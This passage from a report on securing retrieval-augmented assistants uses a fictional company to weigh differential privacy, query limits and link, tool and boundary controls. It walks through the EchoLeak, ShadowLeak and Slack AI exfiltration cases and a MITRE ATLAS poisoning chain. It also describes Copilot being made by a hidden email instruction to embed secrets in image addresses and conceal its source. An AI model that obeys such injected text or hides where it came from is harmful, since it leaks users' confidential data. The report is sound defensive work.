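The average was 66.8%, compared with 46.1% for IKEA. A "retrieved" document entered the context for an answer, but the attacker did not necessarily obtain its wording. When Yao and colleagues built a rival assistant from the answers, it could reply to only 38 to 53% of test questions. The samples were also small. A thousand questions that retrieve ten documents each can produce 10,000 retrievals, ten times the number of documents in the store. Wexcombe's collection of service reports might well be the size of that store, but a large company's archive would take far longer to copy.

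Filters on individual questions barely slow these attacks. A detector based on a language model flagged about 1% of RAGCRAWLER's questions. Wang and colleagues trained another on whole sequences of questions, and it caught 3% of IKEA's activity when they allowed it to flag 1% of normal users. Having a model rewrite each question helped RAGCRAWLER, raising its average coverage with Llama from 69% to 74%, because clearer questions retrieved more varied documents.

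### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect the answers. The system adds randomness, so that an observer can't be confident whether a particular document was in the store. Let D and D′ be two stores that differ in one document, M the randomised system and Y any set of possible answers. The definition requires

$$\Pr[M(D)\in Y]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in Y]+\delta$$

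The number ε, the privacy budget, limits how far the document can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With δ = 0, nobody can win the membership game more often than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time:

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The win rates are upper limits, so a system with ε = 10 may resist real attacks quite well. But the guarantee does not rule out an attack even better than the one by Naseh and colleagues.

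Each answer also uses up part of the privacy budget. Under the simplest accounting rule, the ε values of successive answers add up, so 30 answers at 0.1 each allow a total of 3 and a win rate of up to 95%. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) accounts for the privacy loss of each response, but an operator has to control the total over all of a user's responses. The definition protects single documents, so the guarantee is weaker for a person or organization that appears in several. If five reports concern the same hospital, an ε of 1 per report becomes up to 5 for the hospital.

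Low values of ε can ruin the answers. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) compares the perplexity of several methods, where lower is better, on the Enron emails with GPT-2, a very old model. Ordinary RAG scored 2.87, and the model without any documents scored 3.31. One differentially private method scored 2.96 at ε = 10 but 42.17 at ε = 1, much worse than using no documents. Another private method scored 5.85 at ε = 1, so the loss in quality depends heavily on the design.

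In *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (2024), Koga, Wu and colleagues use the privacy budget only for words that depend on the sensitive documents. Their system beat a model without retrieval at an ε of about 10. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines many separate responses and adds noise to the result. The method's answers improved as ε rose from 1 to 8 and often matched those it produced without noise.

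Differential privacy suits advice that dozens of service reports support, but it works badly for a new fault that one engineer has just discovered. No design can avoid this limitation, because it follows from the definition. If only one report mentions a fault, the system would be very unlikely to describe that fault correctly without the report. Differential privacy requires a correct description to remain unlikely when the report is in the store, unless ε is large.

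For the same reason, it doesn't stop someone from learning what many documents have in common. Wang and colleagues tested IKEA against a retriever with a small budget of ε = 0.5, which picks a random similarity threshold for each question. IKEA's efficiency fell from 0.93 to 0.55 on the health collection but only from 0.85 to 0.75 on Harry Potter. The retriever also returned about a fifth fewer documents on both collections. Adding noise only to the selection leaves the chosen documents intact in the context, so the model can still repeat a detail that appears in just one of them.

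### Query limits, redaction and leaving things out

A limit on questions is much easier to build. Each answer can draw on at most k chunks, so Wang and colleagues derive a minimum for anyone who wants to retrieve a fraction α of a store of N chunks:

$$T\ge\frac{\alpha N}{k}$$

To retrieve 70% of 10,000 chunks when each question returns five (k = 5), an attacker needs at least 1,400 questions. At 50 questions a day, that takes four weeks, and real attacks need more questions. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the minimum was 70 questions, and RAGCRAWLER took between 8 and 58 times as many. Lowering k also reduces how much an attacker can retrieve. On TREC-COVID, 1,000 questions retrieved about 28% of the documents with k = 5 and over 60% with k = 20.

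Code can enforce the limit for each account, but an attacker with 20 accounts would need less than two days instead of four weeks. Wexcombe should tie customer accounts to something scarce, such as a pump's serial number. A limit also doesn't protect a single sensitive report, because one well-chosen question may reveal its contents.

Output redaction checks the finished answer. Wang and colleagues blocked answers that overlapped too much with the retrieved text. On the health collection, this cut the efficiency of one of the copying attacks from 0.41 to 0.04, but IKEA's fell only from 0.87 to 0.85 because that attack never involves asking for exact wording. Code can also remove every string on a list of customer names. This will reliably catch the names as written, but it will miss descriptions that identify a customer, such as "the children's hospital by the harbour".

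Leaving a secret out of the index is the only one of these controls that protects it completely from the assistant's users. Wexcombe could replace customers' names and addresses in the reports and delete any passwords before indexing, but it would first have to find every instance, including those in summaries and tickets made from the same reports.

| Control | Does it hide one document? | Does it stop copying of the store? | Main cost |
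|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Yes, within a limit that weakens with every answer | No, widely shared facts remain visible | Less precise answers, and none that depend on one document |
| Query limits | No | It slows copying, unless the attacker has many accounts | Some honest users reach the limit |
| Output redaction | No | It blocks exact wording but misses paraphrases | The system blocks some legitimate quotations |
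| Leaving text out of the index | Yes, if every copy is left out | Yes, for the omitted text | The assistant can't use the text |

Removing the names from the service reports and setting a query limit would provide most of the privacy protection needed. Differential privacy might be worth its drawbacks for a hospital that wants to answer questions about thousands of similar patients.

### EchoLeak, from an email to an outgoing request

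In the remaining kind of leak, the person asking the question is the victim. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the researchers' account:

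| Step | Boundary | What failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends an employee an email with hidden instructions | Outside authors to the mailbox | Anyone could write to this source, and a classifier missed instructions worded as a normal business request |
| The employee asks Copilot a question, and it retrieves the email | Outside text to the context with internal files | Nothing kept the stranger's email apart from confidential material |
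| The model follows the email and puts confidential details into a web address | Retrieved text to the model's instructions | No code separated the two |
| Copilot checks its answer for outside links | Model output to the chat window | The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but not an alternative one |
| The chat window loads an image from that address | Browser to the internet | The browser allowed only approved sites, but an approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request |

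The employee didn't have to click anything, because the window loaded the image automatically. The attacker could then read the confidential details in the image address that their server received. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer didn't show where the instruction had come from.

At the last step, the data still got out even though code outside the model enforced a rule. The browser correctly refused unknown sites, but the Teams service was approved and made a request for someone who was not, which made it another confused deputy. A list of approved destinations can be bypassed if any service on it makes requests for unapproved parties.

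Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a production AI system, but the theft was a demonstration by researchers.

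In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor described a similar leak in Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat program Slack. An instruction posted in a public channel could make the assistant put a secret from another user's private channel into a link, and the secret leaked if that user clicked it. Slack released a patch. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes link-based leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Amazon Q for Business. The Copilot leak was discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July.

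### Controls on links and images

Amazon fixed its leak by no longer rendering links, so addresses in answers appeared as plain text. The chat program enforces this rule whatever the model writes. The user can still copy the address into a browser, but no data leaves automatically.

Wexcombe's assistant needs to link to its sources, but the model doesn't have to write the addresses. If it cites chunks only by number, as recommended earlier against forged documents, code can take each address from the metadata. An address with 1,000 characters chosen freely from an alphabet of 64 can carry 6,000 bits, enough for a short personnel note. A choice among eight fixed links carries only three bits, and an outsider who can't see which link the employee opens learns nothing from it.

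Images need a stricter rule because browsers load them without a click. The simplest is to load no images from answers. If support agents need diagrams, the chat program can show copies that Wexcombe stores itself. A content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load content from, provides a second barrier if the first has a bug. The policy should list exact addresses where possible and exclude any service that redirects to other addresses or fetches content from them.

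Converting the model's answer to plain text and then adding only the features the company wants, such as bold type and numbered citations, is safer than searching the answer for dangerous links and deleting them. As EchoLeak showed, deleting links works only if the filter recognises every form that the chat program would display as a link.

### Controls on connections and tool calls

Data can also leave from the server without passing through the browser. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might show no sign of it. The researchers reported that the attack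 worked every time in repeated tests.

On its own server, Wexcombe can block such requests with a firewall. The assistant needs to reach only the embedding supplier, the vector database, the language model's host and the ticket queue, so the firewall can block every other destination, even when the request comes from the model or a hijacked parser. A company that rents a complete assistant has to ask the provider for this control.

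A tool that only reads web pages can send data too, because the address it requests can contain a secret. If Wexcombe adds web search, code outside the model could turn it off for the rest of a session once the context includes a personnel file or service report. The drawback is that an agent would sometimes have to start a new session to look something up.

The ticket function needs the same care, because opening a ticket sends text outside the company if the ticket system emails a copy of every ticket to the customer who reported the fault. Wexcombe's code should take the recipient from the customer record, never from the model's output, and keep the assistant's text in an internal field until an employee releases it. The code can enforce that pause and show the employee the exact text and recipient, but the employee may still release the text without reading either.

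Reddy and Gujral recommend several of these controls, along with two statistical safeguards, better input filters and tags around outside text. Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. This is a stronger protection because EchoLeak worked only when a stranger's text and confidential files were in the same context. But if an employee switches it on, Copilot can no longer tell them what a customer wrote last week.

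## Assessing which boundaries are enforced

Wexcombe could have a login page, a firewall, an injection detector and a warning in the prompt without knowing which of them would stop an attacker who kept trying. To find out, someone has to go through the boundaries one at a time and answer six questions about each:

1. What is the asset, the thing the company could lose?
2. Which parties are on the two sides of the boundary?
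3. What rule should hold between them?
4. Which component applies the rule?
5. Can anyone get past without going through that component?
6. What happens if it fails?

The rule is the hardest part to write, and its wording largely determines what kind of control is possible. Code can apply "a chunk goes only to its permitted readers" by comparing two identifiers, but it can't apply "forum posts must not mislead anyone" because that requires judging meaning. If a team can't state its rule as a comparison code can make, it probably has a statistical safeguard, however the product is marketed.

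Each control falls into one of four classes, depending on the answers. A control is integrity protection if code compares data with a signature or hash, access control if code checks a request against a list of permissions, and a statistical safeguard if a model or a human reviewer judges the content. Its class is "none" if no component applies the rule, even when a contract or a staff policy requires it.

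The table assesses Wexcombe after the main changes recommended so far: a separate process for parsing, signed records, a permission filter inside the search, and tickets that wait for an employee's approval.

| Boundary and asset | Rule | What applies it | Way around it | If it fails | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authors to sources: the wiki's text | Only employees edit the wiki | The wiki's login | A stolen password, or a wiki page that displays forum posts | A stranger's text carries the label "staff wiki" | Access control |
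| 2. Sources to ingestion program: passwords and personnel files | The parser can open only the current file | The operating system | A flaw in the operating system | A hostile file takes over the parser and reads every personnel file | Access control |
| 3. Ingestion program to embedding supplier: the text of every chunk | The supplier doesn't keep the text | A contract | The supplier keeps it anyway | Personnel notes leak from another company | None |
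| 4. Ingestion program to vector database: text, vectors and metadata | The assistant uses only records with a valid signature | Code in the assistant | A stolen signing key | Altered advice or permissions take effect | Integrity protection |
| 5. Administrators to vector database: the whole store | Only named accounts on permitted machines connect | The firewall and the database's login | A port that skips the login, or a stolen backup | An outsider reads or deletes everything | Access control |
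| 6. Employee to assistant: the user's identity | The identity comes from a valid login token | Code in the assistant | A stolen session | Someone searches with a colleague's rights | Access control |
| 7. Assistant to embedding supplier: employees' questions | The supplier doesn't keep the text | A contract | The supplier keeps it anyway | Questions about illness or pay leak | None |
| 8. Retriever to vector database: personnel notes | A chunk goes only to its permitted readers | The filter inside the search | A shared cache, or a direct search with the assistant's key | A support agent reads a colleague's warning | Access control |
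| 9. Retriever to reranker: the choice of evidence | The most useful honest text ranks first | The reranker | Text written to score well | A false procedure displaces the right one | Statistical safeguard |
| 10. Assistant to language model: control of the answer | The model takes no orders from documents | The model's training and a detector | A new wording | The model tries to do what a stranger's post asks | Statistical safeguard |
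| 11. Language model to browser and ticket queue: private text | No images load, and no ticket leaves without approval | The chat program and the ticket code | An employee who approves without reading | Private text reaches an outsider | Access control |

Before the changes, the last column would have been "none" for boundaries 2, 4 and 8, even though Wexcombe had passwords on everything. This is why a company can pass an ordinary security review and still leak personnel files through its assistant.

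Each row covers one rule, and a boundary can enforce one rule well and another badly. At boundary 1, for example, the wiki's login restricts who may edit a page, but nothing ensures that the page is true. At boundary 9, the limit of one forum post per answer is access control because code checks each chunk's source label, but the order of the remaining chunks depends on a model's estimate. A full table should have a row for every rule the team relies on, and Wexcombe's would probably have thirty or forty rows.

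The rows also depend on one another. The filter at boundary 8 checks the user's identity from boundary 6 against a list of readers protected by the signature at boundary 4. If either input is false, the filter can work correctly and still return a file the user shouldn't see, so it makes sense to test the inputs before the filter.

### Six tests

Any wrong result in a test of integrity protection or access control is a bug to fix, whereas a test of a statistical safeguard measures how often the safeguard works. Wexcombe can run most of the tests below on a copy of its system with invented files and accounts. It should also make the direct calls against the real database, because firewall rules on a copy are often different.

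| Test | What the tester does | Correct result | Where a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records | Changes a word, a vector entry and a permitted reader in separate records, restores an old version of a record and deletes another | The assistant rejects every altered record, and the check of the whole store reports the old and missing ones | Signature checks and reports on the whole store |
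| Marked document | Puts an invented phrase in one tenant's file, then asks about it as a user from another tenant | The search returns the file to its owner and never to the other user | Identifiers of retrieved chunks, with the user and the filter |
| Revoked access | Removes a test user's right to a file and repeats the same question every few minutes | The file disappears from the results within the promised time | Permission decisions, with times |
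| Deleted source | Deletes a document, then looks up its identifier in every replica, cache and restored backup | No copy can reach an answer | Deletion jobs and identifiers of retrieved chunks |
| Direct calls | Connects to every port of the database from an ordinary laptop without a password, then tries to write with the assistant's key | The firewall or the database refuses | Firewall records and database logins |
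| Marker instruction | Adds a harmless order to a forum post, such as ending the answer with the word "heron" | The model rarely obeys | Retrieved chunks, answers and attempted tool calls |

Every test of a refusal needs a matching request that should succeed. If a search as the other tenant doesn't find the marked document, the filter may have worked, or the ingestion program may have skipped the file. Repeating the search while logged in as the file's owner shows which. Wexcombe has no tenants, so the test can use two technicians with separate personnel files instead.

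The tester should include the exact invented phrase in the question, so that the forbidden chunk would rank first if the filter failed. The tester should then inspect the list of retrieved chunks. An answer that omits the personnel note is weak evidence that the filter worked, because the language model may have received the note and left it out by chance. The tester should then repeat the question through every other route to the text, such as cached answers, summaries, graph links and tickets.

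A test of revoked access measures how long a user can still retrieve a document after losing the right to it. A change to a right set on a single file can reach the index sooner than a change to one inherited from a folder or a nested group, so each case needs its own test. If human resources expects access to end within an hour but it lasts until the next night's synchronisation, the filter is still an enforced boundary, but it applies outdated permissions until then.

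The marker instruction measures how often the model follows instructions in untrusted text, but it is a weak test of the code that is supposed to contain the model. Suppose the ticket code has a bug that lets a forum post trigger a ticket. If the model attempts this once in 500 questions, a hundred tests will probably miss the bug. A better test replaces the language model with a short script that requests the forbidden ticket every time. If the code refuses each request, the boundary holds even when the model follows the injected instruction.

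Besides each question and answer, Wexcombe's logs have to record the user's identity, the filter the assistant sent, the identifier and version of every chunk in the context, and every tool call, including those that code refused. Wexcombe should log identifiers and hashes instead of the text itself. Otherwise the log becomes another copy of the personnel files, which all the engineers can probably read.

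Some failures don't show up in logs. If someone changes the vector of a page about inlet valves so that no question retrieves it, each search still looks normal. A weekly test of fifty questions, each with a known best chunk, would show that the page had dropped out of the results.

### Measuring each stage separately

A planted text does harm only if the ingestion program indexes it, the retriever returns it and the model acts on it. The chance of all three is

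$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{indexed})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{indexed})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose Wexcombe's moderators remove half of all hostile forum posts before the nightly ingestion run, the retriever returns 60% of the remaining posts for the question they target, and the model acts on 10% of those it receives. Then a hostile post has a 3% chance (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03) of affecting the answer to one such question.

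A single end-to-end test would also give 3%, but would not show what to fix. Another company might get the same figure with moderators who catch 95% of hostile posts and a model that follows the instructions in every post retrieved (0.05 × 0.6 × 1). That company depends almost entirely on its moderators, and if they missed a post, its risk would rise to 60%. Separate figures also make published results easier to use. A study that pastes the hostile text straight into the context measures only the last factor, so its success rate overstates the risk to a system that often fails to retrieve such text.

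The multiplication works only if each factor describes the posts that survived the previous stage. Suppose half of the test posts copy the user's question. The retriever always finds them, but the model never acts on them. The other half are persuasive. The model acts on 50% of these when it receives them, but the retriever finds only 20%. If one team tests retrieval on all the posts and gets 60%, and another pastes all of them into the context and gets 25%, their product is 15%. The true figure is 5%:

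$$0.5\times1\times0\;+\;0.5\times0.2\times0.5=0.05$$

The tester should therefore follow the same posts through all the stages. The error can also be in the opposite direction if the posts that are easiest to retrieve are also the most persuasive.

Time matters too, because the ingestion program decides once whether to index a post, while every later question gives an indexed post another chance. With the figures above, an indexed post affects 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of the questions it targets. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one bad answer after n questions would be

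$$0.5\times\left(1-0.94^{\,n}\right)$$

That is 3% after one question, about 35% after 20 and nearly 50% after 100. The questions aren't fully independent, so the real figures would rise more slowly. They can't exceed 50% because the moderators keep half of the hostile posts out of the index. On a busy support desk, halving the share of hostile posts that get indexed may therefore prevent more harm than halving the rate at which the model obeys them, although both changes look equally good in a one-question test.

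### What 300 clean tests show

If a safeguard has a true failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099$$

If 300 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A common shortcut for estimating this bound is to divide 3 by the number of tests, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean tests. If Wexcombe's staff ask 20,000 questions a year that retrieve a hostile post, a failure rate just under 1% could still mean almost 200 failures a year.

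The tests must also be independent, and they often aren't. A team might write 30 hostile posts and ask ten questions about each. If the outcome depends mainly on the post, the team has closer to 30 independent tests than 300, and the upper bound is about 9.5%.

Even if all 300 test attacks fail, an adaptive attacker may still succeed. The calculation assumes that future attacks resemble a random draw from the same pool as the tests, but an adaptive attacker chooses text that works. Suppose one wording in a thousand gets past the detector and succeeds every time. There is a 74% chance that 300 random tests include no such wording (0.999³⁰⁰). An attacker with a copy of the detector can try a few thousand wordings in private and post only one that works. If the tests missed these wordings, Wexcombe would measure a failure rate of 0%, although the true average would be 0.1% and the rate against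 this attacker would be 100%.

Few published defences have been tested against that kind of opponent, though Xu and colleagues name RobustRAG as one exception. They recommend testing each control separately against an attacker who knows everything about it except secrets such as keys. For a detector, that means giving the testers the model and letting them practise attacking it.

Xu and colleagues warn against ranking defences by the headline numbers in papers, which measure different things. PoisonedRAG's 97% is the share of known questions for which five planted texts produced the attacker's chosen answer. The 0.49 reported for the Topic-FlipRAG attack measures a shift in the stance of answers on a topic. RobustRAG's 69–71% is certified accuracy, where higher is better for the defender. To make results comparable, Xu and colleagues propose a card that states the attacker's knowledge, access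 and budget, the system's configuration, whether the attacker adapted, and the effect on ordinary answers and speed. Wexcombe should record the same details for its own tests so that it can tell next year whether a better score came from a better defence or an easier test.

An attacker can also adapt to an enforced boundary, but rewording a question won't help against a filter that compares identifiers. They have to look for a route the filter doesn't cover, such as a forgotten port, a cache or a second key. For these controls, testing 20 different routes is therefore more useful than testing 300 wordings of one request.

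### Four frameworks for finding what the table missed

A table like Wexcombe's lists only the boundaries somebody thought of. Four published frameworks can help find others: the survey by Xu and colleagues; the catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues; the top-ten list from OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance; and MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

| Framework | What it helps decide | What it leaves out |
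|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Which research to read about a given stage | How likely each attack is in a particular company |
| Nouyep and colleagues | Which known risks apply to a type of system | Combinations of attacks, and direct access to parsers and databases |
| OWASP | Which problems deserve money and attention first | A separate ranking for RAG |
| MITRE | What steps an attacker might take, and in what order | Which of those steps would work on a particular system |

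### The survey's count of attacks and defences

Xu and colleagues collected 135 works published up to April 2026. Fifteen of them mainly evaluate security. The survey sorts the other 120 by the first point in the pipeline where the attack or defence acts:

| Stage | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved text and generation | 1 | 21 |
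| Theft of private knowledge | 16 | 19 |
| Total | 64 | 56 |

Most attacks begin at the knowledge base, but researchers mostly try to stop them later, when the hostile text is already stored and the defence has to recognise it or limit its effect. Xu and colleagues add that many of these defences look for text that stands out, while recent attacks produce fluent text that fits its surroundings. They suggest relying more on provenance and on patterns across many questions.

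The survey also notes whether each paper deals with a fixed set of questions or records that the attacker knows beforehand, or with future questions and documents that nobody has listed. The unlisted kind appears in 31 of 64 attack papers, compared with 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of 15 evaluations. A defence that worked on a hundred known questions may do worse against a post about a whole topic, or against someone who copies the store one question at a time. Wexcombe's tests should include questions that the testers hadn't seen when they wrote the hostile posts.

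Most attacks that hide instructions in retrieved text start by planting a document, so the survey counts them under the knowledge base, and the "1" doesn't mean they are rare. The "4" omits other ways of protecting a knowledge base, such as logins, signed files and isolated parsers, because engineers seldom write RAG papers about them.

A language model screened the full texts and judged 552 works eligible. Experts chose 132 of these and then added three more. A different choice from the same 552 could have changed the counts noticeably. A gap of 42 to 4 is probably too large to come from selection alone, and Nouyep and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a smaller collection, with 31 attack papers and nine defence papers. But Xu and colleagues say their figures show structural patterns, not exact measurements of the field.

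### OWASP's vote and its incident data

OWASP's list ranks ten risks for all applications built on language models. According to SC Media, the 2026 edition puts prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, poisoned data and models, uncontrolled use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of the model's output. "Excessive agency" means that a model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires.

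Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents, which ReversingLabs says came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

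The two sources disagreed most about misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. It rose from ninth place to seventh. Excessive agency, on which they agreed, rose from sixth to third. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

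That may be true, but the incident data can't confirm it, because a less serious problem would produce the same low count. The choice of databases could also explain the count. Vulnerability databases are good at recording flaws in specific product versions, such as a flaw in version 1.10 that is fixed in version 1.11. When an assistant follows instructions in a forum post, there is no version number to list, and the company may never notice the incident. The data also doesn't show how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many systems were in use or how many attempts failed.

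The list splits RAG's problems among at least five entries, so the rank of any one entry understates their combined importance. Ninth place for the vector and embedding entry is therefore not a reason for a RAG operator to delay securing the vector database. That entry covers manipulated search results, text extracted from embeddings and poor separation of data. According to SC Media, it includes tenants who infer something about other customers' documents even though authentication works. A poisoned forum post could also fall under prompt injection, data poisoning or misinformation, and a leaked personnel note under disclosure of sensitive information.

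The ranking is more useful for deciding where to spend money first. Excessive agency ranks third, which is a good argument for requiring approval for Wexcombe's ticket function before buying a better injection detector. OWASP's advice supports that order. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP tells developers, much as David C does, to limit what a fooled model can do and where its output can go. The entry on hidden context adds that developers should treat everything in the prompt as discoverable and keep passwords out of it.

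### Building an attack from MITRE's techniques

ATLAS groups attack techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. Its July 2026 version has several entries specific to RAG. Someone testing Wexcombe could string them together like this:

| Step at Wexcombe | Technique in ATLAS | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A customer learns from a help page that the assistant reads the forum | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Nothing |
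| The customer writes a post that matches a common question | Retrieval Content Crafting | The reranker, a statistical safeguard |
| The ingestion program indexes the post | RAG Poisoning | Moderators, a statistical safeguard |
| Invisible text in the post carries an instruction | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Cleaning, which removes some kinds of hidden text |
| The assistant copies a personnel note into a ticket addressed to the customer | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The permission filter, and the employee who approves the ticket |

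The exercise shows that Wexcombe has no reliable protection until the last step. If the person asking works in human resources, the filter correctly lets the note through, and the approval is the only protection left. An assessor who works row by row considers each boundary alone and could easily miss this.

MITRE labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "realized" means that attackers have used it in real incidents. The first four techniques in the table are "demonstrated" and the last is "realized". These labels can help a team choose between scenarios, but they don't measure how often an attack succeeds.

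The ATLAS entry RAG Credential Harvesting suggests a test that the other frameworks don't. It describes attackers who search an assistant for passwords left in indexed documents. Wexcombe can search its index for passwords, remove them, and then plant a fake one that grants no access. Any attempt to use it would mean that someone had been looking for passwords, and the login system would record the attempt even if the assistant's own logs were incomplete.

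### Filtering 41 risks for one company

Nouyep and colleagues' catalogue, from October 2026, connects each part of a RAG system to the attacks it allows, the software weaknesses they exploit, the resulting risks and the available remedies. It lists 41 risks and 72 remedies, taken mostly from 43 publications. Its most practical feature is a filter that removes or relabels risks according to six properties of a system. For Wexcombe's staff assistant it gives:

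| Property | Wexcombe | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of RAG | Text only | Removes five risks that need a knowledge graph, images or sound |
| Source of documents | Open, because of the forum | None |
| Network | Internal | None |
| Conversation memory | Off | Removes one risk |
| Location of the language model | Cloud | Marks three confidentiality risks as more serious |
| Can take actions | Yes, it opens tickets | Adds an attack surface |

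That leaves 35 of the 41 risks, three of them marked as more serious. In Nouyep and colleagues' example, a public shopping search engine that handles images, 40 remain. They say the filter is mainly useful for telling risks apart, not for removing them. If Wexcombe dropped the forum and indexed only internal sources, four poisoning risks would get the label "mitigated". That is relevant to the meeting about whether to keep the forum.

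The result for tickets is less helpful because the catalogue contains no attacks for the surface that tickets add, so turning on the ticket function doesn't change the list of risks. A manager who relied on this list would see no added security risk in letting the assistant act, although OWASP ranks excessive agency third.

The filter also accepts only one value per property. Wexcombe has a public forum, a wiki for employees and a closed personnel system, and "open" describes only the forum. Running the filter once for each source would be more informative. The filter also covers where the language model runs but not where the embedding model runs, so a company with its own language model and a rented embedding service would get no warning about the text it sends to that service.

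The catalogue lists no remedy for five of its risks. One of them is conflict between retrieved passages, although ReliabilityRAG checks passages for contradictions. A missing remedy may therefore mean only that the relevant paper wasn't among the 43. One person extracted the data, and nobody has yet tried the catalogue on a working system. It also treats attacks one at a time, so it has no entry for a chained attack like EchoLeak, which succeeded by crossing five boundaries in a row.

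### Do preprocessing and indexing have a direct attack surface?

Nouyep and colleagues split the early pipeline into acquiring documents, preprocessing them and indexing them. They argue that outsiders supply documents to the first stage, whereas preprocessing and indexing are internal and "expose no direct attack surface". They accept that an attacker can reach the two internal stages indirectly, through a document that enters earlier.

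For parsers, the claim is true only if "direct" is read narrowly. The flaws in Tika and Unstructured caused harm in the parser, although an attacker first had to get a hostile file in through acquisition. Controls at acquisition, such as an allowlist of sources or a signature, would have helped only if they kept that file out. Wexcombe can't keep forum attachments out without losing the forum's pictures and logs, so it needs the isolation at boundary 2. A catalogue that lists no attack surface there won't prompt anyone to build that isolation.

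The claim is not generally true of databases. Anyone who could connect to the open Chroma databases that UpGuard found, or to the unprotected port in Milvus, could read records without submitting a document first. MITRE also lists vector databases among the systems an intruder may move to from elsewhere in a company's network.

The filter that Nouyep and colleagues provide takes the network into account, but its strongest setting, "isolated", removes two risks on the operator's word. Many of the people who ran those open Chroma databases would probably have described them as internal. Nouyep and colleagues could answer, with some justification, that these are faults in particular installations and that a properly protected database is internal by design. An assessor who uses the catalogue should add separate rows for the parser and the database, and should mark them "internal" only after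 trying to connect from a laptop without a password and failing.
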